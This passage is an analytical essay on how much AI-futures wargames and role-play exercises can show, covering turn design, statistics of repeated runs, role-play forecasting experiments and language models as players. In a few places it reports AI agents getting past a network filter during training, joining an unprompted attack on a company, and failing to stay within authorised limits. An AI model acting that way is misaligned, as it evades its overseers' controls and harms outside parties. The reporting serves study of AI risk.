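Turns can vary in length. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes a game that the firm Valens Global ran about climate change, new weapons held by non-state groups, and changing ideas of sovereignty. The game began in 2026, five years after it was played, and jumped to 2036 midway. An AI game could instead use shorter turns as the technology speeds up. Six turns of 24, 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months would cover six years and spend half the session on the last year. The facilitator would need a dated calendar for elections and would have to adjust the limit on actions per turn, since two actions in a three-month turn would let a government act eight times a year. Players would also notice the turns getting shorter and conclude that something important was about to happen.

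Organisers can hide the end date too. After the fourth turn, the facilitator could roll a die at the end of each turn and stop the game on a 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the earlier points for careful and rushed research apply, and each company stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes for the rest of the game. If another turn follows with probability δ, staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, and rushing is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so an even chance of another turn is just enough to sustain an agreement, but two teams that expect each other to rush will still rush. One game in eight would reach a seventh turn, so the organisers would need to book the room for longer. Players who know when the booking ends will have a good idea of when the game ends.

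Play could also continue for at least one turn after the first deployment, with no victory declared until then. Players would have to deal with the systems they built by cutting corners and the wars they started. Rivals would have to decide whether to trust a deployed system, since it might not be obvious at first that it was unsafe. But the facilitator would have to invent a world with radically transformative AI, where even expert players have no experience to draw on. A participant playing the AI, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, could share that work. The extra turn works best with a hidden end date, because players who knew that play would stop exactly one turn after deployment would rush in that turn instead.

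## Whether a played outcome is evidence that it is plausible

Hidden end dates and varied turns would remove some distortions from a run, but anyone who reads its record still has to decide what to conclude about the real future. The Northgate run reached 2030 with a secretly stolen model and a licensing law close to collapse. A reader could believe any of four things about that outcome:

| Claim | Meaning | Support it needs |
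|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone can describe it without contradiction | One description |
| Plausible | It could happen by steps that informed people find credible | One path, and informed people who have checked each step |
| Probable | It is likely, given what we know now | Odds for this path and for every other path to the same end |
| Robust | It comes about under many different conditions | Runs with different players, rules and starting points |

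Almost anything that happens in a game is conceivable, because somebody has just described it. Robustness and probability are easier to confuse. If the Chinese team steals the model in nearly every run, regardless of who plays, the theft is robust to changes of player. It may still be improbable, because every run starts with the fictional company Northgate spending nothing on security, and a real company might spend a lot. A law that passes only if the present government wins re-election isn't robust, but it is probable if the government is far ahead in the polls.

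Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that scenario methods help decision-makers prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". The gap between the two can be wide. As an illustration, take a path of five steps, each with the 58 per cent chance of a matrix-game move that nobody argues for or against. Informed people could accept every step, since each is more likely than not. The chance of the whole path is

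0.58⁵ ≈ 0.07, or about 7 per cent.

Each step added to a game's record makes the exact path less likely, although the detail may make the story easier to believe. The end state can still be likely if many paths lead to it. For example, five mutually exclusive paths with a probability of about 7% each would together give it a probability of about a third. But a run of the game follows only one path, and the players have no reason to look for the others.

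### Four premises

Someone who calls an outcome probable because it keeps happening in games relies on four premises:

1. Players choose as the real actors would.
2. Rulings track how the world would respond.
3. The runs are independent of one another.
4. The outcome recurs because of the situation and not because of the rules.

Showing that an outcome is plausible requires much less. The players only have to make choices the real actors *could* make, and the rulings only have to give results that *could* happen. A single run is enough, so independence and recurrence don't matter.

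### Whether players choose as the real actors would

Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, partly because no subordinate protests a dangerous order. In Cold War games, American teams often lost the ships carrying their landing forces by leaving them in exposed positions.

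If Rubel is right, aggressive moves in AI games are weaker evidence than restrained ones, so the Chinese invasions of Taiwan in Intelligence Rising would count for less than the agreements to pause. But many of that game's players already worried about AI, which would make them more willing to pause than real leaders, so the direction of the bias depends on who plays.

Some players also stop trying. Rubel writes that when the organisers forbid the enemy team a reasonable move, its players may turn cynical and choose very differently from then on. Others "fight the scenario", objecting to its details so that they have an excuse if they lose.

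*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) makes the best case for taking players' choices seriously. Its argument starts from research on fiction. Readers believe a story at first and only afterwards sort out what the author invented, and they put less effort into this when they can't act on the story. Players have to act on it and explain their actions to others in the room, so a game feels more like real life than a novel does. In one experiment the paper cites, students given a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer than others to confirm that he was the first American president. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much".

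Even if players feel involved, that doesn't show they choose as the real actors would. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing role-players' choices with real decisions in past conflicts.

Perla and McGrady also describe a fault they call the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers and players assume that nothing will go wrong and nobody will misbehave. They doubt that a game about the Iraq war could be realistic if it left out something like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which most American designers would not have wanted to imagine. In an AI game, the equivalent might be a Northgate manager who hides a failed safety test to protect a bonus. If nobody plays that move in 40 runs, the most likely reason is that players find it embarrassing or dull, so its absence is weak evidence that it is implausible.

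### Whether rulings track the world

Rubel thinks the outcome of a rigid game with good rules deserves some weight, because the players' decisions and the rules produced it and an analyst can trace it back to its causes. In a free game, the umpires often start from the situation the next turn needs and deduce what must have happened to bring it about. Rubel still values free games for exposing flaws in plans, but says nobody can use them to see "who would win".

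Rubel saw the problem in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. A small group of experts played the American national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them for quick, aggressive decisions. This let the commanders strike first and win an overwhelming victory. Afterwards, the game was judged to have shown that using computer networks to speed up command was very valuable. Rubel thinks the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that judgement. An AI game in which the president agrees within minutes to seize Northgate would have the same weakness.

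A single wrong number can also make a game's outcome implausible. In June 2001, former officials played out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three. Nunn later told Congress that the players had been "desperate", which was a reasonable response to the numbers they had. The AI Futures Project's exercise depends on its progress multiplier in a similar way, so if that number is badly wrong, the run will be implausible even if the players act sensibly.

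Dice cause a different problem. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small fleet beat a larger one because its player rolled a 1 or a 2 on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which has odds of about three in 10,000. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a player on the losing side complained. Rubel sympathises. The die stood for everything the rules left out, and he thinks those things would all favour one side far less often than the die's odds imply.

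Rubel defends the Japanese umpires at Midway on similar grounds. The U.S. Naval Institute blames deference to the planners, but Rubel writes that the dice had given high-flying bombers a very improbable hit and that the umpires were right to restore the carrier. He thinks the planners' real mistake was ignoring a question raised in the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway, as they later did. Nobody needed a die roll or an umpire's ruling to see that such an ambush was plausible.

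### Forty-three runs that count as about nine

Edward Parson, whose conditions for role-play Avin and colleagues adopted, wrote a 1996 chapter called *What Can You Learn from a Game?* According to a summary on a wargaming blog, *Parson* (2007), he found games unsuitable for most experiments, mainly because they are hard to replicate under controlled conditions. Perla and McGrady agree that a role-playing game is hard to repeat and impossible to replicate the way a computer repeats a simulation.

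Repetition with the same facilitators has a further weakness, because two runs by one person resemble each other. Let ρ measure the resemblance, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for runs that always agree. If each facilitator runs *m* games, *n* games in total hold about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For an illustration based on Intelligence Rising, divide its 43 games equally among three facilitators, which makes *m* about 14.3, and let ρ be 0.3. The denominator is then 5, and 43 games count as about nine. Nobody has measured ρ. At 0.1 the games would count as 18, and at 0.6 as five.

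This weakens even the firm finding that no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern. About 40 independent decisions not to delay would have made a delay rate above 7 per cent unlikely, but nine make only rates above about 28 per cent unlikely.

Running more games with the same facilitators would hardly help. With three facilitators and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent games can never exceed 3/0.3 = 10. Ten facilitators running four games each would produce the equivalent of 21 independent games. The same kind of limit applies to thousands of runs in which one language model plays every part. Even an effective number of nine may be too high, since the three facilitators also share the beliefs they built into the game.

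A finding can also recur across games because the same players or commentators repeat it. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined findings from many games and gave more weight to those that came up most often. The same senior people attended game after game, and when an expert repeated a favourite opinion at each one, the system counted the repetitions as separate findings.

### What recurrence is evidence of

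Rubel also describes a hypothetical case in which two games sink several ships of the same new type. In one, the umpires were carefully testing the ships' defences. In the other, they sank ships on purpose to see how commanders handled reports of losses. An analyst who counts both will conclude that the ship is vulnerable.

Something similar could happen with catastrophes in AI games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. A game with the second purpose would probably include catastrophes whether or not the real world is heading for one.

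Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Consider the claim that governments will regulate advanced AI too late, and a reader who gives it a 30 per cent chance. In this illustration, the game's governments act too late in 90 per cent of runs if the claim is true of the world, and in 80 per cent if it is false, because the rules slow every government down. After a run in which they act too late, the reader should believe the claim with probability

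(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

The run has moved the reader from 30 to 33 per cent. Now take a game in which governments act too late in only 60 per cent of runs if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The same result moves the reader to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

The pattern is rarer in this game, yet seeing it is much more informative.

With enough independent runs, a reader could eventually tell apart the two rates in the 90-against-80 game. But with the equivalent of ten runs, chance typically shifts an observed share by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 10 points between the rates. The 40-point gap between 60 and 20 per cent would usually be visible. These rates are also guesses, and designers who have never varied their rules have little basis for making them.

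Recurrence can still be good evidence. In the 1920s and 1930s, players in games at the Naval War College repeatedly found that an American fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands. Many officers preferred to sail there directly, and the Navy took years to give up the idea fully. The result probably recurred because it depended on distance and fuel, which the games' designers could get right. AI games have a few constraints of this kind, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, but no comparable measurement exists for a president's willingness to seize a company.

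Rubel advises analysts to stop counting how often something happens across different games and instead combine the games' separate findings into a fuller picture of the problem. Staff at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, want more analysis of patterns across games and are building an open archive of game data to support it. The disagreement partly disappears when the games share the same rules. An article from CIMSEC, an organisation that publishes on naval affairs, suggests that several games with the same rules could show how factors relate to one another, but that running enough of them is difficult.

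### Hypotheses, and claims that one run can refute

Many of these writers think that games can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Rubel calls the knowledge from a game "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects. He builds on John Hanley's classification of what people don't know about a problem. A navy searching for a submarine may know the odds that it is in a given area, and can calculate with them. When two opponents choose freely, the odds depend on what each expects of the other. Hanley recommends wargames for the hardest problems, where people don't even know which factors matter. The future of AI probably belongs in this group. That is a good reason to play games about it, but it also means that nobody can read probabilities off the results.

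Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them supports the same modest view. It comes from his 1987 essay *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, quoted at length in the economics blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020). Schelling says that games motivate people and let them try policies they would not yet propose seriously, but that none of this explains why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same results. In his view, only the discovery of unlisted possibilities sets games apart. This is an argument about where ideas come from, and a possibility that surfaces in play is no likelier to come true than one somebody thought of at a desk. The blog post adds that even a simple supply and demand model can bring up possibilities an analyst had missed.

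Parson also thought past games were valuable mostly for creativity and insight. He doubted that they could teach decision-makers the essence of a complex problem, because the designers would have to understand it first, and the players may know more than the designers about what matters in practice. So he wanted participants to have the standing to criticise a game's design, and a sober debrief in which they test its lessons against their own experience. By the definition used here, that debrief determines whether a played outcome is plausible, provided the participants are informed about each step.

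How much a game can support also depends on its purpose. In her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, the RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguishes four types of policy game:

- system exploration games, in which participants pool their views of how a problem works;
- alternative conditions games, which compare decisions under different circumstances;
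- innovation games, in which participants look for new options;
- evaluation games, which judge an option against some standard.

An innovation game succeeds if it produces a good idea, even if every ruling in it was wrong. Evaluation games need accurate rulings, so they are the hardest to trust for AI. Alternative conditions games bear most directly on whether an outcome is robust. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, officials who commission a game with broad questions will probably get subjects for further analysis, while focused questions more often lead to specific hypotheses.

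A single run of a game can refute a claim that something never happens, so the view that games yield only hypotheses is slightly too strong. For example, Van Riper's first strike in Millennium Challenge 2002 refuted the claim that no sensible commander would attack an American fleet first, because he was an experienced general with good reasons for doing so. But the run could not show how many ships such an attack would really sink.

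If a player was careless, or took a risk only because the game was about to end, the move doesn't refute the claim that no real actor would make it. A player's choice is also weak evidence about actors unlike the player. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the players acting as AIs refused to build their successors. This showed that people could reason their way to a refusal from a misaligned AI's position, but not that a real AI would. If no player makes a particular move in nine runs, that is little evidence that a real government wouldn't.

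A game can also establish facts about its participants. Rubel mentions a disaster exercise in which a state's emergency managers learned that federal help would not arrive unless they formally requested it. That was true outside the game, and they could look it up. An AI exercise could similarly show that nobody in the room knows who has the legal power to shut down a data centre. Findings like these are probably the most reliable a crisis exercise can produce.

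### How to make play more informative

A run is informative to the extent that its result would have been different if the world were different. Designers can make runs more informative in four ways.

Organisers can register predictions before play. For each pattern they care about, they would write down how often they expect to see it if the claim behind it is true, and how often if it is false. If the two numbers are 90% and 80%, the game isn't worth running to test that claim. Players and outside experts could also list the moves they expect and those they think no sensible actor would make. After play, the organisers could count the moves that were on nobody's list, which would measure how much discovery of Schelling's kind the game produced. Writing the lists beforehand also stops people from deciding after the run that a player who surprised them wasn't sensible.

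Designers can also change the rules and play again. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND crisis game built for this. Its organisers could change key variables, "rerun" the game and record play for later analysis, though their hypotheses were still tentative. In Intelligence Rising, the obvious rule to change is the limit of two policy actions per turn. Without it, fewer governments in the game would act too late, and those that did would be better evidence that real governments will. Removing such a rule might turn the 90-against-80 game into the 60-against-20 one.

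Two rival teams could design games about the same question, one expecting governments to react too slowly and the other expecting them to overreact. If each game has the 60-against-20 odds and the teams' errors are independent, seeing late regulation in both would raise the reader's belief from 30 per cent to 79 per cent. The two Cold War games at RAND in the 1950s came close to this arrangement. Their opposite results were useful because either game alone could have persuaded its designers that it had shown how nuclear crises go. RAND staff also criticised each other's methods in writing. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in internal drafts in 1964, and Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

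Finally, organisers who keep a record of rulings and odds can publish it, so outsiders can check each step separately. Someone who knows how Congress works might accept 58 per cent for four steps of the five-step path but give the other one 10 per cent, which would lower the path's chance from 7 per cent to about 1 per cent. Another expert might think the same step was nearly certain, and the two could then argue about that specific step.

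## How well role-play has predicted real decisions

Researchers can test role-play on past conflicts because the real outcomes are known, which is not the case for a game about 2035. They can disguise the names, ask people to act out the dispute, and compare the players' decisions with those of the real parties. The forecasting researcher Armstrong reviewed the early tests in *Role Playing* (2001). Across five real situations, role-players reached the actual decision in 56 per cent of 143 predictions, while people who simply gave an opinion were right in 16 per cent of 172.

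### Real conflicts under false names

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six conflicts. In one, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given to intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Green put the role-players into groups of five, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read their own role and then a description of the dispute. If the two sides had no deal after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, each player chose the result from a short list of possible decisions. In 18 of the 22 groups, the players chose what the real parties had agreed.

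Other people read the same material and picked the most likely decision without role-playing. Green also emailed 558 game-theory specialists, and 21 returned forecasts. Across the six conflicts, 64 per cent of the role-play groups got the decision right, compared with 37 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts and 28 per cent of the forecasts from unaided judgement. Choosing at random from the lists would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

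*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) covered five of the earlier conflicts and three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
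| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

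Nearly all the role-players were university students. They had no special knowledge of subjects such as steel or the Euphrates, but their role-plays predicted the real decisions better than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts.

The benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players rather than from thinking harder about the other side. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked people to put themselves in each party's position in nine conflicts and predict the decisions without acting them out. Second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduate students 31 per cent, when guessing would have given 28. Groups of novices who took the roles and dealt with one another reached the real decision 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who imagines alone how Beijing will respond to an American offer is using the method that barely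 beat guessing.

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also covers a method without players, in which forecasters make structured comparisons with similar past conflicts. Their forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time, which is respectable, but radically transformative AI has few close precedents.

These percentages describe single sessions, and a single session was wrong almost four times in ten. When Green combined the sessions on each conflict, the combined forecast was right for seven of the eight. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and more if the results differ greatly. Few AI games have ten runs of the same situation. Armstrong would treat the share of sessions that end in an outcome as its probability, so if four of five sessions ended in a strike, the chance of a strike would be 80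 per cent.

### Objections to the experiments

The comparison with game theory attracted most of the published criticism. Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, suggested in 2002 that some kinds of conflict may suit game theorists better than others. In response, Green looked up which kinds game theorists had tried to forecast and chose three new conflicts of those kinds. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent accuracy on the new conflicts, but role-play was right 63 per cent of the time.

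The sixth conflict in the original study illustrates the critics' point. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers. Game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time and role-players 76 per cent. With no opponent to react, working out what a self-interested board would do was enough to predict the decision. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the design had favoured the game theorists. He pointed out that without the drug case, game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time, no better than chance, against 61 per cent for role-play.

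It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Five students with some training in the subject rated the experts' explanations of their methods, and the average score for applying game theory was 2.2 out of 10. Ten of the specialists who declined to take part told Green that game theory didn't suit the problems or that the descriptions contained too little information. Green answers that he was testing what game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. That is fair, but it makes this a test of the experts more than of the theory. Experts who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to his commentators, Green (2002) held that none of their concerns threatened his preference for role-play.

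The choice of conflicts is another weakness, and it matters more for games about AI. Armstrong warned that researchers may pick past conflicts with surprising endings because they are interesting, and the table suggests that this happened. On three conflicts, people using unaided judgement did worse than chance. Only 5 per cent foresaw that the Dutch government would give in to the artists, although a random choice would have been right 17 per cent of the time. Something in the description must have misled them. Role-play beat unaided judgement by an average of 44 percentage points on these three conflicts, compared with 27 points on the three where unaided judgement did best. Some of that difference is an automatic result of sorting the conflicts by how badly the judges did, but role-play's advantage is probably smaller on ordinary conflicts.

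Green ran a similar check for game theory. Role-play forecasts had 49 per cent fewer errors than the game theorists' forecasts on the four conflicts the game theorists found easiest, and 45 per cent fewer on the four they found hardest, so the choice of conflicts doesn't seem to have put the game theorists at a disadvantage.

The sample is small because the 105 role-plays in the table cover only eight conflicts, and groups working from the same description are not independent tests of the method. Role-play beat game theory in all eight, which would happen by luck once in 256 tries if the two were equally good. That is convincing evidence for conflicts like these, but Armstrong, Green and their collaborators produced nearly all of it. Armstrong also found that lawyers and psychologists who use role-play widely had done little to check whether its predictions come true.

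### From a pay dispute to the future of AI

Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Armstrong and a co-author as evidence that role-play forecasts better than unaided judgement "in certain situations". The qualification matters because Intelligence Rising differs from the nurses' dispute in several ways that make forecasting harder.

Green's players chose from a complete list of three to six possible decisions, so one had to be right, and even a random choice succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Nobody can write such a list for AI in 2035. If a group's run ends with a stolen model and a failed licensing law, there is also no agreed way to decide whether a similar real future would make that run a correct prediction.

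In the nurses' dispute, management and the union decided the outcome themselves by signing an agreement, so nobody had to adjudicate. In an AI game, a lot depends on facts that no player decides, such as whether a training method works or a finished system is safe. The facilitator settles these with dice or judgement, and players would tell us nothing about them even if they imitated governments perfectly. The experiments therefore support, at most, relying on the parts of an AI game in which people bargain with one another, such as a company's response to a government's terms.

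The people who wrote the descriptions of the disguised conflicts knew how they had ended. Green had people who knew two of the conflicts well, including the nurses' principal negotiator, check his descriptions. This made the material accurate, but hindsight still helps a writer choose which facts to include. This is less of a problem for the football case, because Armstrong based it on magazine reports from before the negotiations. A designer writing about 2030 has no hindsight and has to guess which facts will matter.

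Predicting several turns is also harder than predicting one decision. Green's players started from the real situation just before the decision, but only the first turn of an AI game starts from reality. Each later turn starts from whatever the players did before. If a run contains four decisions as hard as Green's, and players get each one right 62 per cent of the time, they get all four right in 0.62⁴, or about 15 per cent, of runs. In the other runs, the first mistake leads to a situation that the real actors will never face.

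Armstrong also expects role-play to work best when only two parties interact, but many parties will shape AI. His evidence comes from one of the few long series of role-plays that people can check against real events.

### Mock conventions, Vietnam and a power company

From 1908, Washington and Lee University in Virginia held mock conventions to choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office, usually two or three months before the real convention. Participants represented states, interest groups and politicians. Through 1984, they picked the real candidate 13 times out of 18. Opinion polls existed for 12 of those contests. The leader in the polls won the nomination in eight of the 12, and the mock conventions were also right in eight. Armstrong concludes that, with so many parties involved, an elaborate role-play offered no advantage over asking voters.

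The best-known success is a role-play in which high-ranking American officers tested a plan to bomb North Vietnam. Armstrong cites the journalist David Halberstam's 1973 account of it. The exercise was almost certainly one of the SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran in 1964. The officers found that limited bombing would not achieve American aims, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was better overall. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed.

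We can check only part of the game's result. Limited bombing failed, as the players had expected, but we can't check whether not bombing would have been better. A sceptical officer might also have predicted the failure without a game. To learn what the role-play added, we would need the players' written predictions from before the game and the results of the Pentagon's other games from those years.

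Green tells a similar story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999, the government split its remaining generating business into three competitors. Contact's executives role-played the managers of the rival companies in simulated electricity trades. The results contradicted their beliefs about how such a market should and would work, so the executives ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", as the company learned to its detriment. The story is more valuable because the executives' unaided judgement had differed from the role-play, but it rests on one manager's memory in an interview after the event.

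People remember games like these because they seemed right. The Vietnam officers and the ignored power company make good stories, while games that predicted crises that never came tend to be forgotten. RAND's mathematicians ended rounds of their Cold War game in atomic war, which never happened, and nobody now cites that game as a prediction.

The effect on the record can be large. Let *a* be the share of games whose result matched events, *h* the chance that people retell a match, and *m* the chance that they retell a miss. Among the games that people still talk about, the share that matched is

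*ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

Suppose games match the real decision 28 per cent of the time (*a* = 0.28), as guessing did in Green's experiments, and that people retell half of the matches and a twentieth of the misses. Then about 80 per cent of the retold games will be matches. So a method that predicts no better than guessing can still produce a collection of famous successes. The mock conventions' record of 13 right out of 18 is better evidence than either story because it includes the failures.

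### A technology tree that was fast enough

AI games are too recent to have a track record of predicting real decisions, but Intelligence Rising is old enough for a first comparison. Its designers report that its technology tree, which they had deliberately sped up, matched events up to 2024 more closely than their own expectations did. In 2020, however, Avin and colleagues had called the tree's assumption of rapid progress "in no way certain".

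They deserve some credit for this, though perhaps not as forecasters, because they sped the tree up for the sake of play and would presumably have done the same if they had been sure that progress would be slow. Almost any guess of faster progress would also have beaten the experts of the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and professional forecasters underestimated AI on all the benchmark questions that came due in 2024 or 2025. The tree was right that progress would be faster than most people thought, but it has separate lanes for language and reinforcement learning, which today's developers combine in the same models.

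It is too early to check the technology tree's most important prediction, which is when radically transformative AI will arrive. A game that began in 2020 and completed one of the tree's four levels in each two-year turn would reach it by 2028, and a game that needed six turns would reach it by 2032. If no such system exists by 2032, the tree was too fast.

### The game's patterns beside events

The study of Intelligence Rising covers games that ended in July 2024, so later events are a fair test of its political patterns. The table compares six events with the nearest pattern or assumption in the game.

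| Event | Pattern or assumption in the game | Could the event have contradicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order, January 2025 | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president breaks with earlier policy | Yes, but it agreed |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August and September 2026 | Pauses prevent catastrophe but are "perhaps less realistic" | Only slightly |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No team delays deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns | No |
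| Voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | Government policy is usually reactive | Hardly |
| US–China dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Agreements to slow AI are rare | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic lead in AI | The American company to model is a giant such as Alphabet or Microsoft | Yes, and it did |

The change of president is the clearest match. In the games, a new Republican president often dropped the previous strategy, and on his first day back in office Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. But new presidents commonly revoke orders by a predecessor from the other party, so someone unfamiliar with the games would have expected this too. The facilitators also claimed that other states can no longer rely on American agreements after such an election. The talks with China are weak evidence against that, since Trump began them.

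Those talks don't test the claim that agreements are rare. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. Treaties to slow AI down occurred a few times in the games, so even a real treaty would not refute the claim. It would, however, test the more definite claim that at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually cheats.

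The accord is just as hard to score. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, so one could call it reactive, but governments seldom regulate something before it has caused trouble, and a policy that came first would have counted as an exception to "usually". The accord's emphasis on an external auditor does count slightly against the game, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players rarely gave priority to audits of AI companies. How much this difference matters depends on whether the companies give the auditor any real power.

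OpenAI's pauses match the game least well. Besides the two-week pause in the summer, the Press Trust of India reported another in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped work on its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter during training. It paused without a treaty, while its rivals continued. The facilitators had called pauses unrealistic, but they qualified this with "perhaps", so OpenAI's pauses don't strictly contradict them.

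The games were about Alphabet and Microsoft, and that choice of companies proved wrong, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already admitted by 2024. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first. The designers' more general claim, that only a few very well-funded developers can compete at the frontier, has held up better. They doubted that start-ups could keep up without a large partner, and both leaders had one. The claim was a real forecast because it would have failed if a small company without such backing had taken the lead.

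Some patterns can fail only slowly. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories. If we read that as a one-in-three chance spread evenly over twelve years, the chance of an invasion in any two-year period is

1 − (2/3)^(1/6) ≈ 0.065.

The game implied a 93 per cent chance of two years without an invasion, so the fact that none happened is almost no evidence of whether the game was right. Predictions about the theft of model weights are even harder to score, because a successful thief would want to keep the theft secret.

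The comparison so far also starts from the game's list, so it misses events that the game never produced. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described one in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In July, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the game's twelve groups of recurring patterns covers an attack that AI systems start on their own. In Intelligence Rising, hacking is an action a human team chooses, and nobody plays the AI. The AI Futures Project's exercise does have a player for the AI, who could have started such an attack.

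### The decision that nobody has faced yet

The most definite claim drawn from the game is that no team delayed the final deployment over an imminent safety concern. A single clear real-world exception would count against it, whereas claims worded with "often" or "usually" are consistent with almost any outcome.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like an exception at first. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Competitors were close behind OpenAI at the time.

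But the game's result concerns a different decision, whether to deploy radically transformative AI, which wins the game if the system is safe. OpenAI gave up one product release, and it can release the model later or release another. The nearest equivalent in the game is a team holding back an ordinary product, and the study doesn't report how often that happened. No public case yet matches the game's final decision. OpenAI's choice shows that a real company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, which is mild evidence that the players were more reckless than real executives would be.

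Organisers could test their players before that decision by using Green's method to role-play smaller AI decisions that are about to happen. The United States and China, for example, are due to hold their next exchange on AI by November 2026. An organiser could write a two-page description and list four possible results: no meeting, a meeting without a joint text, a joint statement, or an agreement to notify each other of incidents. Ten groups would then negotiate for an hour each and choose one. Green estimates that ten role-play forecasts cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description. If the organiser published the ten results before the exchange, and did the same for the next dozen such decisions, there would be a record of role-play forecasts of AI decisions that included the wrong ones.

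## Language models as players and adjudicators

Recruiting ten groups of players for every decision is expensive. A language model needs no recruiting and can finish a short exercise in under a minute, so an organiser could collect hundreds of runs overnight. How much those runs would add depends on what makes them differ.

### How Snow Globe plays a game

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a program from the laboratory of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The organiser writes an opening situation and gives each player a persona, a short description of that player's outlook or goals. One move goes like this:

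1. The program sends the model the record of the game so far, one player's persona and a question about what that player does.
2. It repeats this for the other players. If several players form a team, a further request has the team's leader merge their answers into one plan.
3. It sends all the plans to the model in the role of adjudicator, with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month."
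4. It adds the narrative to the record, and the next move begins.

Players with secrets get separate, incomplete records, and a person can take over any role through a web page. The model uses free adjudication, without dice or tables. Its output is partly random, so two runs from the same opening differ.

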